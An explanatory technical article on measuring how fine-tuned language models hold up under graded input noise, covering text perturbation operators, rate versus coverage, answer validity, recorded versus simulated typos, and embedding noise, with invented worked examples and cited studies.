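# Measuring how well fine-tuned language models withstand increasingly perturbed inputs

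## What is measured, and the terms needed

Robustness to noise is the degree to which a language model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs contain errors or other disturbances that don't change the right answer. Users mistype, scanning software misreads characters and speech recognition drops words, so a model's score on clean test questions can overstate how well it does in use. To measure robustness, an evaluator disturbs the test inputs by known amounts and records how far the score falls. A fine-tuned model is one that has been trained further for a particular job. The evaluator also has to test it on undisturbed inputs, because training a model to cope with noise can make it worse at that job.

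### Tokens, embeddings and fine-tuning

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. A common word usually becomes one token, while a rare or misspelt word usually becomes several. For each token, the model looks up a vector called an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it to its first layer.

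An evaluator can therefore add noise to the text or to the embeddings. Noise in the text passes through the tokenizer, and its effects are hard to predict from the text alone. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing a single character disturbs the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting a whole word. Noise in the embeddings bypasses the tokenizer, so it changes the tokens' vectors but not the tokens themselves.

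The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. It writes by producing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Training on large amounts of text adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as customer messages labeled with their correct categories. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers requests instead of merely continuing the text. Some models in the older experiments below, such as BERT, output a label or a number instead of text, but the measurement works the same way.

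### The four parts of the measurement

The measurement needs a model, a perturbation with a strength, a score, and a check on unperturbed inputs that the model has not seen.

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input's text or embedding vectors that should leave the correct answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a framework for perturbing existing benchmarks, requires that the expected answer stay the same and that the input keep all the information needed to reach it. Changing "is" to "is not" usually violates the first requirement.

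Strength is how large the perturbation is, in a stated unit. For text, the unit is often the perturbation rate, the share of characters, words or tokens that change within one input. People confuse this with coverage, the share of test inputs that change at all. "20% noise" can mean that a fifth of the characters in every message are wrong, or that a fifth of the messages contain a typo and the rest are unchanged. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

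The score may be the share of correct labels, the share of answers that match the reference completely (exact match), or the share of reference-answer tokens that the model ranks first at their positions (token accuracy). Clean accuracy is the same score on unperturbed inputs.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort customer messages into categories, mixing random typos into the training messages to produce a noise-tuned model. It also fine-tunes a second copy of the original model, the clean-tuned control, in the same way on the same messages without typos. It then scores both models on 500 new messages, first as written and then with a growing share of the characters in every message replaced.

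| Characters replaced | 0% (clean) | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-tuned model, accuracy (%) | 86 | 84 | 81 | 72 | 50 |
| Clean-tuned control, accuracy (%) | 90 | 85 | 77 | 60 | 35 |

Plotting each row against strength gives a robustness curve. At 20% strength, the noise-tuned model sorts 60 more messages correctly than the control, but on clean messages it sorts 20 fewer correctly. At 5%, the two models differ by five messages, which could easily be due to chance.

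Retention is the score at a given strength divided by the same model's clean score. It makes the noise-tuned model look better than the raw scores do. At 20%, retention is 72/86, or 84%, for the noise-tuned model and 67% for the control. At 5%, it is 98% against 94%, even though the noise-tuned model gets no more messages right than the control. If the company's customers rarely mistype more than one character in twenty, the company should probably keep the control.

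The control is easy to omit, but without it the effect of training on typos is hard to isolate. Suppose the original model, before any fine-tuning, scored 55% on clean messages and 30% at the 20% rate. The noise-tuned model would beat it by 42 points under noise, but it would also beat it by 31 points on clean messages, because it has been trained on the task. The control has had the same task training, so any remaining gap between it and the noise-tuned model comes from the typos in training.

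In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small models to continue arithmetic sequences. They corrupted between 10% and 90% of the positions, left the target number unchanged, and scored exact match on 100 held-out sequences per condition. After fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences, the corruption level at which accuracy fell to 50% rose from 40% to 90%. There was no measurable loss of accuracy on clean sequences, but with only 100 sequences, a loss of two or three points would be hard to tell from chance.

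### Where perturbed inputs fall

An example is held out if nobody used it for training or for any tuning decision, such as when to stop training. It is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so it differs from the training examples only in the ways they differ from one another. A legal letter is out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on customer messages, whether or not it was held out. The clean check needs examples that are both held out and in-distribution.

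Perturbed inputs start as in-distribution examples, and the perturbation moves them out of the distribution by a known amount. Customers, for example, hardly ever send messages with a fifth of the characters wrong. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) likewise treats random noise as one type of distribution shift. This type is unusually easy to evaluate because the evaluator knows what changed, knows the right answer, and has the undamaged version of every input for comparison. The evaluator has none of this when the input is a different kind of text, such as a legal letter, and a good score on typos is weak evidence that a model will handle legal letters well.

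Noise tuning changes which inputs count as in-distribution. If a model was trained on random typos at a 10% rate, new messages with the same kind and rate of typos are in-distribution for it, and testing on them shows only that it learned to handle the noise it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) designed the image benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to test unfamiliar corruptions, so they discouraged training on the ones it contains and asked researchers to state clearly if they had done so.

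Researchers can hold out perturbations as well as examples. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) used separate sets of prompt formats for training, testing and a final holdout. For typos and other text changes, they applied the same kinds of random perturbation in every set, so those results measure robustness to kinds of noise the model had seen in training.

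### Average case and worst case

Write $f$ for the model, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ test inputs with their correct answers, and $S$ for a score between 0 and 1. Let $P_s$ be a random procedure that produces perturbations $c$ of strength $s$. Average-case robustness is the mean score over random perturbations:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P_s}\big[\,S(f(c(x_i)),\, y_i)\,\big]$$

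In practice the evaluator draws one or more perturbations per input and takes the mean. Worst-case robustness is the score under the most damaging perturbation within a limit. With $C_s$ for the set of all allowed perturbations of strength at most $s$:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{c \in C_s} S(f(c(x_i)),\, y_i)$$

The minimum is inside the sum, so each input gets its own worst perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the sum, which, read literally, means one perturbation for all inputs and a milder test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-input version for image classifiers. It finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, then counts the images for which that change is larger than the limit.

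The gap between the two quantities can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each question allows 50 different one-letter typos and exactly one of them makes the model answer wrongly. Average-case robustness is then 98% and worst-case robustness is zero. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are changes that someone has searched for in order to cause an error.

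Worst cases are also harder to measure, because the evaluator has to search for them. A weak search misses damaging perturbations and makes the model look better than it is. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high worst-case score may come from a strong model or a weak attack, and that an evaluator can't distinguish the two with the usual fixed set of attacks. An average becomes more precise with more random draws, but it depends heavily on the choice of noise, $P_s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich want the procedure to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. This is a sensible aim, but uniformly random typos probably don't meet it.

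For typing and scanning errors, the average is the natural quantity to measure, and it matters in most of what follows. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, argue for it on the grounds that adversarial changes are rare in ordinary use and most methods for building them need access to the model's internals. The average is not a reliable measure when users are trying to break the model. As a middle ground, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train image classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them.

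Some published "robustness" scores measure stability, meaning whether the output stays the same when the input changes, rather than accuracy under noise or resistance to attack. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines its main quantity as the probability that a prediction stays unchanged under random perturbation, regardless of whether the prediction was right. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats resistance to the worst attack and stability of the output distribution as separate properties. A model that files every message under "billing" is perfectly stable, however many of those labels are wrong. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), which tests eight models on clean text and at four rates of typing errors, warns against mistaking a small drop in score for robustness when a model's clean score is already near the floor and has little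 room to fall.

### Where the practice comes from

Machine translation researchers established noise tests on text before today's chat models existed. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, plotted translation quality against the share of German words they had modified. Swapping two adjacent letters in every word of four letters or more lowered one German-to-English system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 34.2 to 3.4.

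*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the translation quality lost to natural misspellings, while scores on clean text changed by less than one BLEU point. Moradi and Samwald later tested fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo on noisy inputs across five language tasks.

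The graded curve comes more from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich recorded each classifier's error on clean images, then its error under 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. Newer networks made fewer errors overall, but relative to their own clean error they were hardly more robust than older ones. *RoBIC* (2021) criticised benchmarks that score a model at one arbitrary level of distortion, and *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaced the five severities with a continuous range. Scionis and colleagues add that curves can cross, so the ranking of models may change with the strength of the perturbation.

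### Stating the claim before measuring

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, argue that the term always relates something that should stay stable to something that changes, over a limited range of changes and with some tolerance for variation in the first. The claim that a fine-tuned language model is robust can therefore be tested only if it specifies the type of change, its maximum strength, the task, and the model used for comparison. The comparison largely serves as the tolerance, because a loss of 15 points is hard to judge without knowing how much another model loses.

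*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the released model it started from and with a simple baseline that uses TF-IDF, a weighted measure of how often terms occur. The task is to assign each of 195 texts to one of twelve topics.

| Change to the text | Released model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) | TF-IDF baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 92.8 | 88.2 |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 73.8 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
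| 5% of characters edited | 64.6 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| 15% of characters edited | 50.3 | 77.4 | 87.7 |
| All capitals | 47.2 | 76.9 | 88.2 |

Whether the fine-tuned model is robust depends on the perturbation and the comparison. It largely withstands lower-case text without punctuation, but loses 16 points on text in capital letters. At 15% character noise, it loses fewer points than the released model but far more than the baseline, which scores ten points higher at that noise level. An author who chose the row and the comparison after seeing this table could argue either that the model is robust or that it isn't, so the claim has to be stated before the author sees the results.

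In much larger models, robustness also depends on the type of perturbation. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since succeeded by newer models, on six multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the largest drop within each group of perturbations. Word-level changes such as typos lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. Stray characters around the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score more than GPT-5's, by 1.9 points compared with 0.8. Across all the models they tested, a single perturbation changed the relative ranking in 63% of cases.

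Measured robustness also depends on which tasks are tested. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, common misspellings lowered fine-tuned RoBERTa's score by about 33 points when it classified questions and about 22 when it picked out names of people and places. Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which perturbation had already lowered performance by more than 1%. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but their figures don't show how fragile models are on tasks in general.

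A falsifiable claim for the invented company would be that, on held-out customer messages with 20% of the characters in each replaced at random, the noise-tuned model scores at least ten points above its clean-tuned control, and that on clean messages it scores at most two points below it. As far as 500 messages can show, the model in the company's table meets the first condition, with a 12-point lead under noise, but fails the second, because it scores four points below the control on clean messages.

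## Perturbing the text at graded strengths

The claim about customer messages covers one kind of error, random replacement of characters, at one strength, 20%. Customers also hit neighboring keys, leave out words and add irrelevant details. An error of one kind at 20% can do far more harm than another kind at 20%. An evaluator has to choose an operator, a procedure that makes one kind of change, and then a scale for increasing the strength of that change.

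### One message, eight operators

The table applies eight common operators to a message that belongs in the category "returns".

| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| None | I want to return the small lamp because the switch is broken. |
| Character substitution | I want to retqrn the small lamp becaxse the swibch is broken. |
| Keyboard typo | I want to retirn the small lamp because the swotch is broken. |
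| Scanning error | I want to retum the sma11 lamp because the switch is broken. |
| Word deletion | I want to return small lamp because the switch broken. |
| Shuffling | I want to return the lamp small because the is switch broken. |
| Replacement | I want to return the little lamp because the switch is broken. |
| Distractor insertion | I want to return the small lamp because the switch is broken. My sister has a green one. |
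| Non-standard tokenization | The text stays the same, but the model receives "return" as "re" and "turn". |

Character substitution replaces a character with a random one, whereas a keyboard typo replaces it with one from a neighboring key. Scanning errors swap characters that look alike, such as "rn" and "m". For all of these, and for word deletion, the natural measure of strength is the perturbation rate.

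The other operators need their own units. Moradi and Samwald shuffled a run of consecutive words, so the length of the run is part of the strength. A distractor leaves every original word in place, so its strength is the amount of text added.

Some evaluators set perturbation strength by the number of edits per input instead of a rate. Moradi and Samwald capped the number at one, two, three or four. One edited word is 20% of a five-word question but only 4% of a 25-word review, so the same number of edits is a stronger perturbation on datasets with shorter inputs.

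### Equal rates, unequal damage

Suppose an operator replaces each character independently with probability $r$. A word of $L$ letters escapes untouched with probability $(1-r)^L$, so the chance that it contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-r)^L$$

If each character is perturbed independently with a probability of 10%, a five-letter word has a $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, chance of being changed. Deleting words at the same rate affects only 10% of them.

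| Character rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-letter words with an error | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% | 67% | 92% |
| Ten-letter words with an error | 10% | 18% | 40% | 65% | 89% | 99% |

Perturbing about 2% of characters damages as many five-letter words as perturbing 10% of words. Long words are more likely to be damaged than short ones, which matters because the short words are often ones the model can do without, such as "the" and "to".

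Published typo rates don't all use the same unit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a program that imitates keyboard slips, and set the number of typos as a share of the number of words. In a text of 100 five-letter words, their 10% rate produces ten typos, while a 10% character rate changes about 50 letters. Plotting both results on the same horizontal axis would make keyboard typos look mild simply because there are far fewer of them.

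### Token-edit distance

Counting damaged words still doesn't account for the tokenizer. One way to do so is to tokenize the clean and perturbed texts and count the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Dividing this count by the number of clean tokens gives the normalized token-edit distance.

Suppose the lamp message has 13 tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop, and the tokenizer splits "retum" into "ret" and "um". Changing "return" to those two tokens takes a substitution and an insertion, so the distance is 2/13, or 0.15. Deleting "return" is a single edit, so the distance is 1/13, or 0.08.

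Tao and colleagues used this distance to measure the fourfold to tenfold gap between character and word noise, comparing the two at equal rates with five tokenizers. The gap was sixfold to tenfold at a rate of 10% and narrowed toward fourfold at higher rates.

Much of this gap comes from the number of edits, although the paper attributes it to the effect of a single character edit. At a 10% rate, a text contains several times as many replaced characters as deleted words. The gap per edit is smaller in the paper's figures, with one character substitution changing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one word deletion changing 1.0 to 1.7.

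Tao and colleagues then measured how 18 decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time, responded to noise. The models came from nine families and had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They were tested on 1,000 sentences from five datasets at 13 noise levels from 0 to 50%, with fewer levels for the two largest models. At each level, the team compared the model's next-token probabilities after the clean text with those after the noisy text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Subtracting this divergence from one gave a curve of retained agreement for each model.

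The 18 curves were closer together under word deletion than under random character substitution. Their spread (the standard deviation across models divided by the mean) averaged 2.0% over nonzero noise levels for word deletion and 4.8% for character substitution. On a subset of eight models, the spread was 5.5% for keyboard typos, 4.9% for swaps of adjacent characters and 4.6% for scanning errors, so realistic character errors separated the models about as much as random ones did.

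These percentages measure how much the models differ from one another, not how much accuracy they lose, and they depend on how the curves are scaled. When Tao and colleagues divided each model's divergence by the level at which it stopped rising, the spread was 5.7% for word deletion and 7.0% for character noise. Character noise still had the larger spread, but by a much smaller margin.

The difference probably arises because tokenizers split misspelt words differently. The evidence comes mostly from sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector. Across nine of them, the spread under character noise was 14.2%, but among those that shared one tokenizer it was 5.6%. A fine-tuned model and its clean-tuned control normally share a tokenizer, so comparing them removes this source of variation, but it returns when the comparison includes a model from another family.

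Tao and colleagues also kept the share of corrupted characters constant and varied only how the errors clustered. When they corrupted blocks of 12 neighboring characters instead of scattered single characters, token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, because the errors touched fewer words. The spread between the embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. To define a test, the evaluator therefore has to state both the rate and how the operator distributes its edits.

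Token-edit distance is a poor horizontal axis for comparing different kinds of text noise. In the same study, a word edit moved the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit at equal token-edit distance. The lamp message shows why. Writing "retum" disturbs more tokens than deleting "return", but it leaves most of the word to guess from, while the deletion removes the request.

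The decoder-only models showed a similar pattern. In a subset of them, a 10% perturbation rate gave a mean divergence of 0.30 for character noise and 0.17 for word deletion. Character noise therefore caused less than twice the divergence of word deletion, though its token-edit distance was more than six times as large. Token-edit distance is worth reporting beside the perturbation rate, but it can't replace a separate curve for each operator.

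### Changing the tokens but not the text

Non-standard tokenization changes a text's tokens but not its spelling, whereas a misspelling changes both. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, called the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows many others.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the word "revolution" as an example. If the vocabulary contains the whole word, its canonical tokenization is a single token. The same letters can also reach the model as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or as ten separate characters. The text is identical in every case, so the correct answer stays the same.

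Steger and colleagues grade perturbation strength by the number of splits per canonical token, with levels of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3. Each split adds one token, so three splits per token make the sequence four times as long. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the length ratio, which is the number of tokens divided by the number in the canonical tokenization.

Models can handle this better than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks and calculated average retention.

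| Model | Random tokenization | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Retention generally fell as the tokens became smaller, but a few tasks improved. Splitting code into characters raised Llama's score on describing what the code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. Grouping the digits of long numbers from the right instead of the left raised its score on addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. The canonical tokenization was evidently a poor way to present those inputs, so perturbing it isn't always harmful. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that the English results don't transfer to other languages.

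A fine-tuned model can be much more fragile. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters inside words. With canonical tokenization in both training and testing, it scored 94.0%. Tokenizations drawn at random from all the valid ones lowered the score by 29.8 points. The model was small and the task depended on spelling, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuned models in general. But it shows that high retention in a released model does not guarantee high retention in a version fine-tuned on a narrow task.

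Training on randomly split tokens removed most of the loss, but the result depended on how the splits were drawn, even at the same average number of splits. StochasTok, an existing method, repeatedly cuts a token into two pieces that are both in the vocabulary, so it can't produce "re", "vol" and "ution" if the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution". With 0.1 splits per token in training, StochasTok left a drop of 11.7 points, while a method that draws evenly from all tokenizations with the chosen number of splits left 4.8. At 0.5 splits per token, StochasTok's drop was only half a point, and the model scored 94.8% on canonical inputs.

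Non-standard tokenization is also a useful comparison for typos. If a model loses 15 points to misspellings but only 3 to tokenizations with a similar token-edit distance, unfamiliar tokens alone probably don't explain the loss from misspellings.

### Rate and coverage

An evaluator can also make a test harder by perturbing more of the inputs. This changes coverage but not the strength of each perturbation, and the resulting plot contains almost no information.

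Let $a_i$ be the model's score on input $i$ when clean, and $b_i$ its expected score on the same input at a fixed strength $s$. If the evaluator perturbs each input with probability $q$, regardless of what it contains, the expected score on that input is $(1-q)a_i + q b_i$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A(q)] = (1-q)\,A_0 + q\,A_s$$

where $A_0$ is clean accuracy and $A_s$ is accuracy when every input is perturbed. This is a straight line between two numbers that the evaluator can measure directly.

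The invented company's noise-tuned model scored 86% on clean messages and 72% when every message had 20% of its characters replaced. With only half the messages perturbed this way, it must score 79% on average, and with a quarter perturbed, 82.5%. Running those tests would add only chance variation from which messages the program picked. Average accuracy follows a straight line as the share of perturbed messages grows for every model, including one that fails completely on any perturbed input, so a steady, gentle slope on this plot is not evidence of graceful degradation.

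The formula holds for any score that is an average over inputs, such as accuracy or exact match. It doesn't hold exactly for BLEU computed over a whole test set or for F1, because neither is an average over inputs.

Coverage still helps predict performance in use, and the evaluator can calculate its effect. The clean-tuned control scored 90% on clean messages and 60% on perturbed ones, while the noise-tuned model scored 86% and 72%. If a fraction $q$ of the company's messages are as garbled as the perturbed test messages, the two models' expected scores are equal when $86 - 14q = 90 - 30q$, which gives $q = 0.25$. The noise-tuned model is therefore the better choice only if more than a quarter of the company's messages are that garbled.

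Coverage can also fall below 100% by accident. At a character error rate of 2%, a 50-character message has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of receiving no errors. MulTypo rounds the number of typos to the nearest integer, so a four-word input at a 10% rate gets none. An operator that draws on a list of common misspellings can't change an input that contains no word on the list. As a result, the low end of a robustness curve mixes clean and perturbed inputs in proportions the evaluator didn't choose. The evaluator can show this by reporting the achieved rate and the share of unchanged inputs at each level.

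### Keeping the right answer right

All these calculations assume that the reference answer is still correct after the perturbation, which is often false for some operators. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare perturbed texts with the originals. For character edits, repeated words and changes to the number or tense of verbs, participants judged 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. For word deletion, synonyms, negation and word order, they judged only 39% meaningful and consistent with the label. They judged that 12% needed a new label and 49% no longer made sense.

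Replacing words with synonyms is riskier than it looks. The program replaced "precious stone" with "valued rock" in a question about pure carbon, and "diameter" with "diam" in a question about golf balls. Character edits can also be harmful, because one wrong letter turns "now" into "not" and one wrong digit changes the answer to an arithmetic problem. A distractor is harmless only if it is irrelevant. In a message about returning an item, "My sister wants to return hers too" is relevant, and "I have decided to keep it" reverses the answer.

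Invalid inputs, whose correct answer no longer matches the reference, make a model look more fragile than it is. Suppose a model answers 80% of the valid perturbed inputs correctly, but 15% of all perturbed inputs are invalid. If the model gives the reference answer on a fifth of the invalid inputs by luck, its measured score is $0.85 \times 80 + 0.15 \times 20$, or 71%. The nine-point difference is measurement error. The share of invalid inputs usually rises with perturbation strength, so the error lowers measured accuracy more at the high strengths where readers look for a breaking point.

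Leaving certain parts of the input unchanged prevents many of these errors. Zhao and colleagues put no typos in the task instructions or in numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three". They accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. Excluding numbers also raises the typo rate among the other words. If 20 of 100 words are numbers, ten typos fall on the remaining 80, a rate of 12.5% rather than 10%.

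Answer options in multiple-choice questions also need to be protected from perturbation, because one wrong letter can make two options the same. Answer spans, the parts of a passage that the model has to copy, need this protection too. If a typo changes "Utrecht" to "Utrwcht" in the passage, a model that copies the typo fails an exact-match test, while one that corrects the spelling passes.

Which parts of the prompt to protect depends on the perturbation operator. Ghosh and Jyothi retokenized the instructions and answer options along with the question, which was safe because the text stayed the same. They exempted only the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's request) and the special tokens that structure the prompt.

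No list of protected parts catches every problem, so someone has to read a sample of the perturbed inputs. For three risky operators (deletion, negation and synonyms), Moradi and Samwald had annotators check perturbed inputs, correct the labels where possible and discard the rest until they had 200 usable inputs per dataset. Each check took about a minute. They didn't do this for shuffled texts, although they classed word order in their user study as an operator that may change the meaning. Some of the accuracy models lost on shuffled inputs may therefore come from questions that no longer made sense.

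A workable audit takes 100 perturbed inputs for each operator at each strength. The annotator does the task on the perturbed text before seeing the original, because a reader who has already seen the clean sentence can decode almost any misspelling. This effect probably made the 94% in Moradi and Samwald's study too high. After comparing the two texts, the annotator marks each input as valid, valid with a new label, or unusable. At a minute per input, auditing one operator at five strengths takes a little over eight hours.

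If all 100 inputs checked at a given strength are valid, the true share of invalid ones is probably below 3%. If 15 are invalid, the evaluator should either repair the inputs at that strength by hand or end the curve before it. The annotators' accuracy on the perturbed texts is also worth keeping, because failures on messages that people can't read are weak evidence that a model lacks robustness.

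### The matched baseline

A perturbation operator may change more than it is meant to. A typical word-deletion program splits the text at whitespace, removes some words and joins the rest with single spaces. This also removes line breaks, indentation and double spaces, even at a deletion rate of zero. If the evaluator compares the model's score on this output with its score on the original text, the curve begins with a drop caused by the changed whitespace rather than by missing words.

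Tao and colleagues ran into this problem and computed the clean reference on text with the same spacing as the perturbed text. Using the raw sentences would have exaggerated the spread between models. Suppose a model scores 86% on raw messages, 84% once the spacing is normalized, and 80% once the program also deletes 10% of the words. Deletion lowers the score by four points, but a comparison with the raw messages would show a drop of six. On computer code or tables, where indentation carries meaning, most of the apparent damage could come from the change in spacing.

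Evaluators should pass every test input through the complete perturbation program at strength zero and check that the output matches the original file. If it doesn't, the curve should start at the score on that output, with the score on the untouched text reported beside it. The same applies to programs that convert text to lower case, separate punctuation from words or replace accented characters.

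### Simulated and recorded typos

Random character substitution is easy to control, but it produces errors that people rarely make. MulTypo comes closer to real typing. It alters longer words more often, never changes a word's first letter, replaces characters only with neighbors on the same row of the keyboard, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. English readers judged on average 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard. Sentences with high typo rates looked less natural in every language tested.

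Tests can use recorded errors instead of simulated ones. Zhao and colleagues took misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and compared them with MulTypo's typos and with typos that ignored keyboard layout, inserting all three at the same rates. They tested Gemma-3-4b, a small instruction-tuned model, on five tasks in up to four languages. The scores on school mathematics problems were as follows.

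| Source of typos | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the keyboard | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Recorded in Wikipedia edits | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| Simulated by MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

MulTypo was milder than the recorded typos in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and rate, and at a 70% rate on the mathematics problems the difference was 22 points. These scores don't support the paper's description of MulTypo's effect as generally lying between those of the random and the recorded typos.

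Some of this difference may come from faults in the recorded data, which include edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, and these matter greatly in mathematics problems. Still, typos that look realistic evidently don't always affect a model as real ones do. Moradi and Samwald's older results also suggest this. A random character edit lowered fine-tuned RoBERTa's score on question classification by 12 to 17 points, about half as much as common misspellings did.

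A dictionary of recorded misspellings covers only some words, so it may not reach high error rates on every input. Typos collected from Wikipedia are those that survived until another editor corrected them, and hurried customer messages may contain different ones. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) uses both random and recorded errors, inserting random punctuation at rates of 10%, 30% and 50% and separately replacing words with recorded misspellings.

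A similar division suits most evaluations, with simulated noise giving a finely graded curve and recorded errors at their natural frequency showing which part of that curve matters. If typos in the company's real messages lower a model's score by three points, and the simulated curve reaches a three-point loss when 4% of characters are changed, then the results near 4% matter most.

### Choosing the levels

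The levels should start at zero, with the unperturbed text passed through the same program as the rest. The next few should cover the range that occurs in use, which the evaluator can estimate by counting errors in a sample of real inputs. For character noise, these levels need to be close together. A rate of 10% damages 41% of five-letter words, so a test with 10% as its first nonzero level can miss most of the decline in performance. Reasonable defaults are 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40% for character noise, and 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% for word deletion, where damage grows in proportion to the rate.

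Measuring perturbation strength by the number of edits per input can make it impossible to see how performance falls under weak perturbations. In Moradi and Samwald's question-classification test, RoBERTa lost an average of 17.1 points with at most one character-level edit per question and 18.9 with up to four. Nearly all of the drop came with the first edit, which is the smallest step a count allows. Longer inputs would have allowed a weaker starting perturbation, because one edit would have changed a smaller share of the text.

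Each level should also keep all the errors from the level below it and add new ones. To do this, the program can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each character, use it at every level, and perturb the character whenever the number is below that level's rate. Every error at 5% is then also present at 10%, so a drop in score between the two levels can't come from swapping one set of errors for another. Both models being compared should receive the same perturbed files.

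The strongest perturbation should reduce a model's score to its floor, the score it gets when the input contains no useful information. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy with four equally common categories and 50% with two, but a fine-tuned model may have a higher floor if one label is more common than the others and the model defaults to it. Replacing every character with a random one and scoring the model's answers measures the floor directly.

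The same maximum perturbation rate doesn't reduce accuracy to chance on every task. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on clean text and tested it with 30% of the characters replaced. It scored 57% on a two-way sentiment task, only seven points above chance, and 46% on a four-way news task, 21 points above chance. If accuracy levels off at 46%, an evaluator needs to test a higher rate to tell whether it has stopped falling or is falling more slowly.

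## Adding noise to the embeddings at graded strengths

An evaluator can shift the numbers in an embedding by any amount, so the strength of the noise can rise smoothly from zero. Text noise can increase only in whole steps, because a typo is either present or not. Adding noise to embeddings requires access to the model's internals, so the evaluator can't use this method on models that accept only text through a company's servers.

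### From lookup to answer

The program first tokenizes the input and looks up an embedding for each token. An input of $L$ tokens, with $d$ numbers per embedding, becomes a grid of $L \times d$ numbers. The program then draws a random number for every cell, usually from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies the draws by a scale $\sigma$ and adds them to the embeddings at the chosen positions. The remaining layers run as usual. For token $i$, the model receives

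$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + m_i\,\sigma\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding, $\varepsilon_i$ is the vector of random draws, and $m_i$ is 1 if the token receives noise and 0 if it doesn't.

In a four-dimensional example, the embedding of "return" is (0.3, −0.4, 0.0, 1.2) and the draws are (0.5, −1.0, 1.0, 0.2). Multiplying the draws by $\sigma = 0.1$ gives the noise, (0.05, −0.10, 0.10, 0.02), and adding the noise to the embedding gives the model's input, (0.35, −0.50, 0.10, 1.22). A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The embedding's norm is 1.3 and the noise's norm is about 0.15, so the noise is about 12% as long as the embedding.

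When the noise vector has many independent components, its norm is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. At $d = 4{,}096$, a common embedding size for models with seven or eight billion parameters, $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a norm of about 6.4 for every token, and the actual value rarely differs from that by more than 2 or 3%.

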